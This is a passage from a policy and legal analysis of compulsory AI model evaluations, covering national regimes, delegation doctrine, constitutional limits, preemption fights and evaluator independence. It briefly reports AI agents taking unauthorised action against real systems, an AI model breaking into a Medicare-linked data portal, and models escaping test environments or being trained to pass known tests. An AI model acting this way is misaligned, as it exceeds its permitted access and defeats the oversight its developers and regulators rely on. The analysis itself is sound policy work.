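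Neither the ministry nor South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which the act gives a legal basis, has an express duty to test models. ITIF, an American think tank that mostly wanted lighter rules, argued in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that the institute should have authority to evaluate deployed systems. This authority would let the government check a company's report against the system itself.

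### Britain: testing by agreement

Britain has one of the best-funded public testing bodies, the AI Security Institute, but no law requires anyone to use it. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers created it in 2023 without an act of Parliament, so it cannot order a company to submit a model, fine one that refuses or delay a release. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

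Its tests are nevertheless wide-ranging. Its staff measure what models can do, try to get around their safeguards, and study "human uplift", meaning how much a model adds to people's existing ability to do something dangerous. In July 2026 the institute disclosed 19 events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. A public body can therefore make serious findings without legal powers, but only about the models it receives, and developers with something to hide have the least reason to submit theirs.

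British governments have argued both for and against legal requirements. In October 2023 the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that companies should not mark their own homework, but asked how Parliament could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. In a policy paper of February 2024, his government accepted that every country would eventually need legislation on the most capable models, since voluntary commitments might not match the risks. But it warned that binding rules introduced too early could miss the real dangers, become outdated quickly and stifle innovation.

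Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the voluntary testing agreements were working but that the government would make them legally binding and give the institute more independence. Ministers postponed the bill in 2025, amid concern that it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies.

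The argument about outdated rules is strong against a law that lists particular tests, but much weaker against one that only requires developers to give the institute access, because the institute could change its tests as it learned more. The worry about investment is harder to dismiss, since Britain is a small market for the largest developers and a company could delay a product there rather than submit it. Compulsion might also make developers less cooperative, for instance if their engineers answered only the questions the law required. The government would have to weigh these drawbacks against the risk that a company refuses access just when a model is most dangerous.

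### Canada: a score that determines the duties

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use software to make, or help make, administrative decisions about people. A department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire with more than 100 questions, when it begins to design a system and again before using it. The department must publish the result and update it when the system's functions or scope change.

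Some questions add points for risk, such as whether the people affected are particularly vulnerable, whether a decision is reversible and whether the algorithm is a trade secret. Others give points for mitigation, such as consulting outsiders or testing data for bias. If a project earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the department deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the project in one of four levels.

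| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may decide | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one qualified expert | The system may decide | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one qualified expert | A person must decide | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | Normally at least two experts | A person must decide | Treasury Board |

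Suppose a department wants to automate decisions on a benefit, and its answers produce a risk score of 55%. That puts the project at level III, so an official has to make each final decision. If the department also earns 80% of the mitigation points, the score falls to about 47% and the project drops to level II, where the system may make final decisions without an official.

The deduction rewards departments for taking precautions, but it can also remove the most important one, which is having a human make the decision. The department's own staff answer the questions, and a few optimistic answers could also remove that precaution. Outsiders can challenge the answers once they are published, but departments have far more AI systems than published assessments.

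The directive also requires departments to test their data and systems for unintended bias before launch and to monitor the results afterwards. At the higher levels, the expert reviewers may come from other public bodies, so they may not be independent of the government.

The directive doesn't cover companies, and a bill that would have required them to manage the risks of high-impact AI lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended. A Canadian expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed did not expect the government to adopt general AI rules. The expert also said the country's voluntary code has little influence because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

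### How common are binding evaluation duties?

Schwab and colleagues looked for requirements to conduct risk assessments and evaluations in 20 jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own, including the EU, Britain, Canada, South Korea, Australia, Brazil, India and Kenya. They did not study the United States or China. Five researchers searched laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026, and took provisions only from the original texts. They counted rules aimed at general-purpose AI, but excluded rules for AI in general and anything on defence. When a complete search found no provision, they recorded it as absent. Outside experts then checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

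The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, a category that also includes audits. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had at least one. Only six of the provisions (about 4%) were in binding law, compared with 22% of provisions across all the subjects in the study, which also covered risk assessment, prohibitions and incident reporting.

Ninety of the 136 provisions included self-assessment. Thirty allowed assessment by an independent third party, and some offered a choice between the two. Twenty-three created testing bodies, toolkits or programmes without requiring testing. Most provisions that called for safety testing did not define a failing result, but the Chinese standard sets a numerical threshold for each test.

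Article 30 of the South Korean act encourages companies to seek certification but does not require it. The article, titled "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness" in the official list of articles from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), also provides a basis for the state to support certification by private bodies. This supports the paper's abstract, which states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. The paper's section on evaluation contradicts the abstract by counting Article 30 as such a duty.

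The binding duty on Korean developers, in Article 32, is to conduct a risk assessment. The article does not require testing, although a developer would find it difficult to identify a frontier model's risks without it, and the ministry could specify tests in its notices. With this correction, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act is the only binding provision in the study that requires a developer to evaluate its model.

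Eleven of the jurisdictions in the study have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The institutes in Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and elsewhere can publish a warning but cannot make the developer change anything. In China, which the study does not cover, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can refuse to register a service that fails its tests.

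The numbers describe legal texts, not how companies behave. The researchers made one record for each section of a document, so a country with long guidance gets a high count even if nobody follows it. Companies may also follow guidance that has no legal force. A Japanese interviewee explained that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and Japan's procurement rules require testing from anyone who wants to sell generative AI to the government. The researchers based their categories partly on the AI Act, so the EU was likely to cover them best. The low number of binding duties elsewhere is a more reliable finding, because a binding duty to test a model would have counted under almost any definition.

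### Australia's proposal

Australia may soon require AI evaluations and risk assessments. On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced legislation that would set safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in the country. They would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls during development and deployment, and notify the government of incidents quickly. A new regulator could impose significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The plan would also require risk assessments and continuing disclosures about companies' safety frameworks, White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

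The government was responding to an incident in June, when an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. A review commissioned in September made 18 recommendations, and Albanese said the government had accepted all of them. One was to consider compulsory reporting of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Another was to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations.

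Australia's existing duties mostly concern government use of AI. The state of New South Wales, for example, requires its agencies to follow an assessment framework that includes checking whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it deceives people. A national online-safety standard from 2024 also requires some risk assessment, but Schwab and colleagues found that it applies to suppliers of internet services rather than model developers.

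The announcement leaves the most important details to the legislation. "Allowing" an independent evaluation could mean giving the regulator's own testers full access, or hiring a consultant to read the company's test results. Parliament will also have to decide which companies count as frontier developers, who chooses the evaluators, and whether the regulator can stop a release after a bad result. If the law only lets the regulator fine companies for refusing access, a company could allow the evaluation, get a bad result and still release the model.

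## How is the power delegated, and what limits it?

Legislators cannot write a useful test for an AI model that nobody has built yet, or amend a statute every time models improve. Australia's parliament, like any legislature that wants compulsory evaluations, will therefore have to leave much of the detail to a regulator. Under this arrangement, which lawyers call delegation, the statute sets the aim and the limits, and an agency writes the rules, chooses the tests or decides when to order one.

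A court may hold a grant of power invalid because the legislature delegated too much. More often, at least in the United States, a court finds that the agency is claiming power the legislature never gave it.

### What Congress can leave to an agency

The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, which may not delegate it. But Congress may let an agency work out how to apply a law if the law contains an "intelligible principle". The law must make clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the limits of the agency's authority.

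The test is easy to pass. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a law that makes telephone companies pay into a fund for affordable services in poor and rural areas. The law sets no amount and only requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect a "sufficient" sum. The Court reasoned that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, so the FCC must raise enough to fund the services but no more. The word limits the FCC only because the rest of the statute explains whom the fund should help and which services qualify.

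The Supreme Court has struck down just two statutes for delegating too much legislative power, both in 1935. One let the president ban certain oil shipments but didn't specify when or why he should, and the other let him approve codes of conduct for almost any industry. The Court has upheld laws that tell agencies to regulate in the "public interest", to set "just and reasonable" rates, and to set air-quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". A commentary in the Harvard Law Review, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), calls this nondelegation doctrine "remarkably lax".

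The test for delegation could become stricter. The Court requires more guidance for a power that affects the entire national economy than for one that settles a narrow technical point. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, all three main opinions in the case stressed this idea, which lower courts may develop. A power to test a handful of frontier developers would probably need less guidance than a power over every business that uses AI to make decisions about people.

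The ruling also matters for private evaluators. A private company estimates how much money the telephone fund needs, and the challengers argued that the FCC had given it government power. The Court disagreed because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and has the final say on the figures. By contrast, in 1936 the Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of their industry.

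The proposed FRONTIER Act would license private evaluators, called IVOs. An IVO resembles the fund's administrator because it would report to an under secretary, who would decide whether to act. A law that let a private evaluator forbid a release without government review would be much closer to the coal case.

### Why agencies need clear wording

Courts may read a valid grant of power more narrowly than an agency does. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered an Environmental Protection Agency plan to shift electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. The agency relied on a little-used provision of the Clean Air Act, although Congress had repeatedly declined to create a similar programme. The Court ruled that, under the major questions doctrine, an agency claiming a power of such economic and political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress.

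The major questions doctrine is mainly a threat to officials who rely on old statutes. A new act stating that the Commerce Department may order evaluations of frontier models would provide the clear authorisation the Supreme Court requires. The Federal Trade Commission would have a much weaker legal case if it demanded the same evaluations from every frontier developer under its general power over unfair business practices, which dates from long before AI.

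It is also unclear whether export law lets officials require safety tests. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the White House used existing export law to order Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its Mythos and Fable 5 models. Anthropic then withdrew the models from all users to avoid the risk of breaking the order. If officials had required a safety test before granting a licence, Anthropic could have argued that Congress did not write export law for that purpose. The outcome would be hard to predict, because judges tend to give the executive more freedom on national security.

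Until 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended that practice, in a dispute that resembles the one over who should pay AI evaluators. A fisheries law let the government place observers on fishing boats. The fisheries agency said the law also let the government make herring boats pay for them, at up to $710 a day, though Congress had expressly imposed such costs only on certain other fleets. The Supreme Court held that judges must determine for themselves what a statute means, and sent the case back without deciding who had to pay.

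An AI law that lets an agency "require an independent evaluation" without specifying who pays would invite the same lawsuit. Drafters can avoid it by specifying in the statute who must pay. They can also protect the agency's technical choices, because *Loper Bright* still lets Congress leave a matter to an agency's discretion. If the statute authorizes the agency to choose the test methods, a court checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and gave sound reasons.

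State agencies do not have to follow these federal doctrines, but state courts have their own. In 2014 New York's highest court struck down New York City's limit on large sugary drinks, ruling that the city's health board had made a policy choice that belonged to elected lawmakers. New York's new AI office could face the same objection if it used its general rule-making power to require outside audits. Opponents would surely point out that legislators had removed an audit requirement from the bill.

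### Delegated and implementing acts in the EU

Under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the European Parliament and the Council of member states may authorize the Commission to adopt delegated acts. These are general rules that supplement a law or amend its non-essential parts. The law that delegates the power must define its objectives, content, scope and duration.

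Legislators must decide the essential parts themselves, because these involve political choices. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice annulled rules on sea-border patrols that had been adopted without the full legislative procedure. The rules let border guards stop and search ships, and the Court considered such interference with fundamental rights a matter for the legislature.

Under Article 7 of the AI Act, the Commission can use a delegated act to add a use to the list of high-risk uses only if the use falls within one of the eight areas already on the list and poses at least as great a risk as the uses already there. For example, a tool that ranks vancancies for a job seeker is not high-risk today. The Commission could add it if evidence showed that such tools steered women away from well-paid jobs and did as much harm as biased recruiting tools. Adding companion chatbots in general would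 take a new law, because they fit none of the eight areas.

The Commission can also remove a use from the list if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection. A company that wants its product off the list can therefore lobby the Commission instead of the legislature.

Under Article 97 of the European Union's amended AI Act, most of these powers last five years from August 2024 and then renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either body can also revoke a power at any time. A delegated act enters into force only if neither body objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months.

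Article 291 of the treaty covers implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for carrying out a law without changing it. A committee of member-state representatives usually supervises them. The 2026 implementing regulation on model evaluations, for example, can specify how the Commission's testers get access to source code, but it cannot require developers to do anything that has no basis in the Act.

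#### Giving discretion to bodies outside the Commission

EU law is stricter when the power goes to a separate body. *Meroni* (1958) concerned a scrap metal subsidy scheme that the EU's forerunner had handed to private organisations. The Court of Justice held that such bodies could be given clearly defined executive powers that a court could review against objective criteria, but not wide discretion, because they would then be making policy in place of the institution responsible for it.

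The Court relaxed this position somewhat in 2014, when it ruled on Britain's challenge to the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall). ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or stability with cross-border effects, and only if national authorities had not dealt with it adequately. It also had to consult other bodies, and its bans were temporary. The Court upheld the power because these conditions defined it precisely and courts could review its use.

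*Meroni* does not restrict the AI Office, because the office is part of the Commission. It would restrict an independent AI agency if the EU set one up, as it has for medicines and aviation. Legislators could probably let such an agency order an evaluation when a model met stated conditions, but they would have difficulty letting it decide freely how much risk Europeans should accept. The amended AI Act also limits delegation to notified bodies that assess systems for the AI Office, since the Commission can withdraw the task immediately if they do it badly.

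### Three ways to word the grant

What an agency can require of a developer depends heavily on the wording of the statute. For example, the wording affects whether the agency can make a developer test a new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, pay an outside laboratory to do the testing, and postpone the release until the model passes.

| Wording of the grant | Intelligible principle | Major questions and *Loper Bright* | EU law |
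|---|---|---|---|
| Open: "such evaluations as the agency finds necessary" | Doubtful alone; probably valid if the rest of the act supplies a purpose and limits | Supports ordinary tests, but not clearly the payment or the delay | Too vague for general rules, and too much discretion for a separate agency |
| Bounded: "evaluations sufficient to determine whether a covered model poses a catastrophic risk", with both terms defined | Valid | Supports tests of that risk; payment and delay still need express words | Valid if the act itself settles the main duties and the duration of the power |
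| Fixed: the developer must run six tests listed in a schedule | Little or no delegation to challenge | Little for the agency to interpret | Valid, but changing the list takes a delegated act or a new law |

Under the open wording, the agency can probably order the cyberattack test. The word "necessary" limits that power only if the rest of the act gives the evaluations a purpose, as the telephone statute did. Whether the developer must pay the laboratory is the same kind of question as whether herring boats had to pay for their observers, and a judge would decide it without deferring to the agency. The delay is the weakest part of the order, because making a developer pass a test before release amounts to licensing, and a court would hardly find clear authorisation for a licensing system in the word "evaluations".

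In the EU, the open-ended wording could not be the basis for general rules, because it lets the Commission decide who must be tested and for what. Article 92 of the AI Act also gives the Commission discretion over individual evaluations, but it limits them to two purposes and requires the Commission to consult first.

The bounded wording covers the cyberattack test if the act's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks. The word "sufficient" would then let the agency reject a superficial test that no expert would trust, but it would not let the agency use the same power to check the model for copyright violations.

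The fixed list of six tests is the safest option in court because it leaves the agency almost nothing to interpret. If the list includes a cyberattack test, the developer must run it. But the list would be the least useful option once in force, because the agency could not add a test for models that escape from their test environment, even after many incidents. Developers would also know the tests years in advance and could train their models to pass them.

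A good statute could combine the last two by using the bounded wording, attaching a first list of tests, and letting the agency replace any test with a better one for the same risk. It would also state who pays, who chooses the laboratory, and whether the release must wait. Legislators often leave such questions vague because they can't agree on them, which leaves judges to decide them.

### Limits on using the power

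A valid grant of power does not determine what the agency may do in a particular case. Companies have four main objections to compulsory assessments, and careful drafting can largely address each one.

#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts laws that make companies speak as well as laws that silence them. A risk assessment is a written opinion, so a company can challenge a duty to produce one as compelled speech.

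California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 required companies to write risk assessments for online services that children were likely to use. A company had to judge whether a new service could harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risk. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that this duty probably violated the First Amendment. NetChoice, the trade association that brought the case, said the duty turned companies into "roving censors".

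The ruling threatens AI assessments less than that phrase suggests. The court accepted that a duty to measure and report other kinds of risk might be lawful. It objected because California wanted companies to judge how harmful lawful speech was and then restrict it. The ACLU of Northern California, in *ACLU Cheers Ninth Circuit Decision to Block Content-Based Provisions*, also welcomed the court's view that privacy rules unrelated to content are often constitutional. An assessment of whether a hiring tool rejects disabled applicants concerns employment decisions, so it is much safer from legal challenge than one of whether a chatbot expresses harmful views.

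In March 2026 the same court ruled on other parts of the California law. It narrowed the injunction but found that limits on using children's data, and a ban on manipulative design, were probably too vague because of terms such as the "best interests" of children, according to Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026). EPIC, a privacy group that opposes NetChoice's position, argues in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech’s Campaign for Broad Immunity* that California could delete these terms and keep the substance, and that newer laws in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina already omit them. Drafters of AI laws should also avoid vague terms, since a definition of catastrophic risk that specifies deaths and property damage is much easier to defend than a duty to prevent "detriment".

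A pending case could affect disclosure duties for AI developers more directly. California's AB 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and a federal judge refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. Lawfare expects the appeal to address how strictly courts should review such requirements. In its July brief, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute defended the need for transparency. American courts have usually been more lenient with requirements to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about a product than with requirements to express a view.

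Drafters can therefore ask for measurements where possible. The vendor of an employer's ranking tool could report what shares of equally qualified men and women the tool shortlisted, without having to declare the tool unfair. A company may also find it harder to object to a confidential report to a regulator than to a public statement in its own name. Measurements aren't always enough, because somebody has to judge whether the measured risk is acceptable. But if an outside evaluator or the agency makes that judgment, the company doesn't have to say anything it disagrees with. The compelled-speech objection is therefore weaker against outside evaluations than against compulsory self-assessment, even though developers may find outside evaluators more intrusive.

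#### Inspections without prior review

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. Los Angeles once required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down this rule by five votes to four because hoteliers had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before being punished for refusing it. The Court did not require the police to have a warrant or evidence of a crime.

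A law that let officials walk into a developer's office, demand the records of a model's activity and fine the company on the spot would give the company no chance to object first. To fix this, the law could require a written order with a short deadline and allow the company to contest the order before a judge. The company should have to preserve the evidence in the meantime, since it could otherwise delete records or alter the model before the judge decides.

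The Court allows surprise inspections of a few closely regulated and dangerous businesses, such as mines and gun dealers. In *Patel*, it wanted to keep this group small, and frontier AI developers have no long history of close regulation. A government might still argue that frontier AI now belongs in the group, particularly after models attacked outside computers. But a legislature that relied on this exception would be taking an unnecessary risk, since a review procedure need delay inspections by only a few days.

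Under the EU's amended AI Act, the AI Office can ask for information about the AI systems it supervises by a simple request, which the company may decline to answer, or by a binding decision. If national law requires a judge's permission to enter business premises for an inspection, the Office must apply for it. The judge checks that the inspection is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether it is necessary. Only the EU's Court of Justice can rule on the legality of the decision to inspect.

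#### Trade secrets

In the United States, a company can argue that forcing it to disclose source code, model weights or unpublished test results takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. Such information is valuable partly because competitors do not have it. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice told Roll Call that the auditing and data-sharing rules in the draft Great American AI Act could endanger trade secrets.

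Courts have distinguished between a company giving secrets to the government and the government publishing them. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that a pesticide maker could claim compensation if officials disclosed data they had promised to keep confidential, but not if it had submitted the data knowing that officials might disclose them. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made cigarette companies submit their ingredient lists and let the state publish them. That court's rulings still bind federal judges in Massachusetts, where legislators are now considering public reports on frontier models.

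A company also has to show that it has a secret. xAI claimed that AB 2013 took its property, but the judge in the California case found the claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. That finding is not surprising, since AB 2013 requires only a general summary. A law that required developers to publish their full training methods would be harder to defend.

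Evaluators should have broad access in confidence but publish much less than they see. An evaluator could, for example, examine a model's weights and report publicly that the model helps with a certain type of cyberattack, without describing the weights or the attack. The statute should say who decides on deletions from the public report, because a developer with sole control could easily withhold an embarrassing result by calling it a trade secret.

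#### Proportionality and appeal

EU authorities may not go further than they need to achieve a legitimate aim. An order to hand over a model's weights would be hard to justify if the AI Office could answer its question by querying the model through an ordinary connection. The United States has no equally general principle, but federal courts can set aside an agency decision that is arbitrary or badly reasoned. In both places, an order is easier to defend if the statute lists types of access from least to most intrusive and requires reasons for each step up.

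A developer can use each procedural step to delay, and the public may be using a dangerous model while lawyers argue over whether the evaluators need its weights. Legislators can reduce this problem by letting the agency skip steps in an emergency. They can also let an order take effect immediately but expire soon unless the agency renews it after a hearing.

Companies must also be able to challenge the result. Under the amended AI Act, before the AI Office decides that a system breaks the rules, it must send the company its preliminary findings and give the company access to the file, except for the Office's internal documents. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase a fine. An appeal does not automatically suspend the decision, so the company normally has to comply in the meantime.

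In the United States, the right to a jury may limit an agency's power to impose fines itself. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the financial markets regulator could not impose penalties for fraud through its in-house judges. It is unclear how far this ruling extends to new safety duties. A federal AI law could avoid the question by making the government sue in an ordinary court, as California, New York and Illinois do. The Senate negotiators' draft would let a company challenge a blocked release in federal court, according to Stan.

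### Can the federal government override state mandates?

A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, but an executive order alone cannot cancel a state statute. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 therefore set up a process to discourage and challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to identify "onerous" laws. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) notes that the order named only Colorado's law.

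The attorney general's January 2026 memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, created a Justice Department unit to challenge state AI laws in court. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that this changed nobody's legal duties. Developers must obey a state law until the Commerce Department refers it, the Justice Department sues, and a court issues an injunction.

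The order also directed the FCC to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard would face legal obstacles because Congress wrote the FCC's powers for telephones and broadcasting. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide for itself whether those powers extend to AI developers' safety records.

#### The lawsuits so far

xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to stop Colorado's 2024 impact-assessment law from taking effect. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* counts six constitutional claims, including that building an AI model is an "expressive act" which the First Amendment protects. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, the administration's first step in court against a state AI law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks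 Injunction*.

The Justice Department argued that the law itself violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because it makes companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes between races or sexes yet allows discrimination that promotes diversity. The same argument could apply to other states' rules on automated decisions. It is strongest against a duty to correct differences in outcomes, because a company might meet that duty by treating applicants differently according to race. A company can measure the differences without doing so.

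No court had ruled on these claims when Colorado replaced the law in May. A judge had paused enforcement in late April at the parties' joint request. HR Dive (2026) reported that, according to the order, xAI would file a new motion or an amended complaint within 28 days of any replacement. But the replacement no longer requires impact assessments, so a ruling on it might do little to settle whether a state can require them.

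The administration has continued to support xAI, filing a statement in August that backed the company's challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). The cases in Colorado, Minnesota and California do not challenge the three states' laws on catastrophic risk. Those laws would be harder to attack on equal protection grounds because they do not concern differences between groups. Opponents could argue instead that one state is regulating companies across the country, but the Supreme Court took a narrow view of a similar argument in 2023, when it upheld California's rules on pork from farms in other states.

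#### Override clauses in the 2026 bills

Congress could displace the state laws much more quickly. For three years, the draft Great American AI Act would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use. According to a document from the office of Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, the override would cover California's AB 2013 and part of the state's law on labelling AI content. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would instead be "federalized", and state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. Roll Call points out that the bill's text doesn't distinguish federalizing a law from overriding it.

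Development is hard to separate from use, as American Action Forum explains, because developers keep changing models after release and other companies build products on them. A state rule requiring employers to review their ranking tool's decisions concerns use and would survive. The Massachusetts proposal for regular evaluations of frontier models at least partly concerns development and probably would not survive. If a state required the ranking tool's vendor to test it for bias before each update, the vendor could argue that the rule concerns development, the state could respond that the product is already in use, and a court would have to decide.

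Supporters of an override want one set of rules for the whole country. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the minimum for state laws into a federal maximum. Congress could instead set a national minimum and let states add to it, or override only the state duties that a federal evaluation replaces. The second option would address much of the industry's complaint about duplicate tests while keeping each state's audit until a federal one exists.

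The draft's override of state requirements would end after three years, as would the legal authority of the federal testing centre it would establish. If the centre took two years to license evaluators, developers could spend most of that period without a state or federal evaluation. The FRONTIER Act would also limit state requirements.

Stan reports that the Senate negotiators' unpublished draft would override state AI laws too, and says the main dispute is over who runs the safety tests. Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Ted Cruz, who chairs the committee responsible, told Everett and Gold in September that the committee could not vote on a bill until after the November election, which left only a few weeks before the current Congress ends in January.

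## Who carries out the evaluation, and what may they see?

The Senate negotiators disagree over who should run the safety tests. The choice matters because the people who know a model best usually work for the company that wants to sell it. A law can leave the testing to the developer, require the developer to hire an outsider, allow only outsiders with a government licence to do it, or assign it to a government laboratory.

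| Evaluator | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows the model and its training best | None | Can test throughout training | Fines or lawsuits if it breaks its duties or misleads the public |
| Private evaluator that the developer pays | Varies widely | Weak if it hopes for repeat business | Fast once it has a contract | Mainly to its client, within the limits of the contract |
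| Licensed evaluator | At least the minimum that the licence requires | Stronger, provided the government does withdraw licences | Slow to set up, then fast | Loss of its licence, plus any lawsuits the statute allows |
| Government laboratory | Strong on classified subjects such as nuclear weapons, but may not match industry salaries | No commercial ties, but exposed to political pressure | Depends on its budget and workload | Usually hard to sue |

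The developer can test a model repeatedly during training, whereas outsiders often start testing shortly before release. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that by then an unreleased model may already be helping to build its successor. An evaluation that begins at release would miss the period of internal use.

Evaluators' liability is difficult to set at the right level. If victims could sue an evaluator for every danger it missed, few firms would take the work, and those that did would fill their reports with caveats. Without any liability, a careless evaluator would risk only its reputation. The federal FRONTIER Act would mostly shield licensed evaluators from lawsuits and rely on the threat of losing their licences.

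Some private evaluators take no fee. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers for years. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR relies on donations, and companies provide only access to their models and free use of them. This removes the financial incentive to please a client, but METR still needs the company's permission to do its work.

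Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that under the rules for accountants, an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest.

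Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out conditions for evaluators, including that they should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial conditions. The conditions don't address friendships or the company's control over access, which only a law could remove.

### How a law can protect independence

**Accreditation** means that a public authority, or a body it recognises, checks an evaluator's competence, procedures and conflicts of interest before allowing it to work. The authority can later withdraw permission. EU states authorise notified bodies this way. Accreditation can keep out incompetent firms, but a competent firm may still write a lenient report.

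**Rotation** makes an evaluator give up a client after a fixed period, so the evaluator has less to gain from staying on good terms with that client. In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's financial audit must step down after five years, but the audit firm can stay. The main drawback is that a new evaluator has to learn how the developer's systems work.

With **random assignment**, the authority picks the evaluator at random, so a developer can't choose a lenient one. Under **central payment**, developers pay into a common fund, which pays evaluators a fixed fee whatever they find.

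Supporters of licensed private evaluators argue that governments can't hire enough specialists or update their tests quickly enough. Private firms could pay higher salaries and compete to develop better methods, while the government would set the goal and check the results. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have called this a regulatory market.

The main objection is that the firms would also compete for the clients they judge. A developer choosing between two licensed evaluators may prefer the one less likely to find a problem, and both evaluators know this. There is some evidence of this from finance. A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

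Licensing addresses this objection only if the government discovers which evaluators are lenient. The government could wait for a disaster, as the FRONTIER Act partly does by revoking licences after failures, or routinely repeat some of the evaluators' tests. A field experiment in India tested routine checks combined with random assignment and central payment.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could cause heavy pollution to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to change these arrangements for some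 factories and compare the results.

The old system already had accreditation and rotation. Audit teams had to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off an auditor for false reports. Yet factories in the comparison group paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when the measurements for a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

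The sample was 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system ran for two years and differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per factory in the first year.
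- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges did not compete for the same audits.
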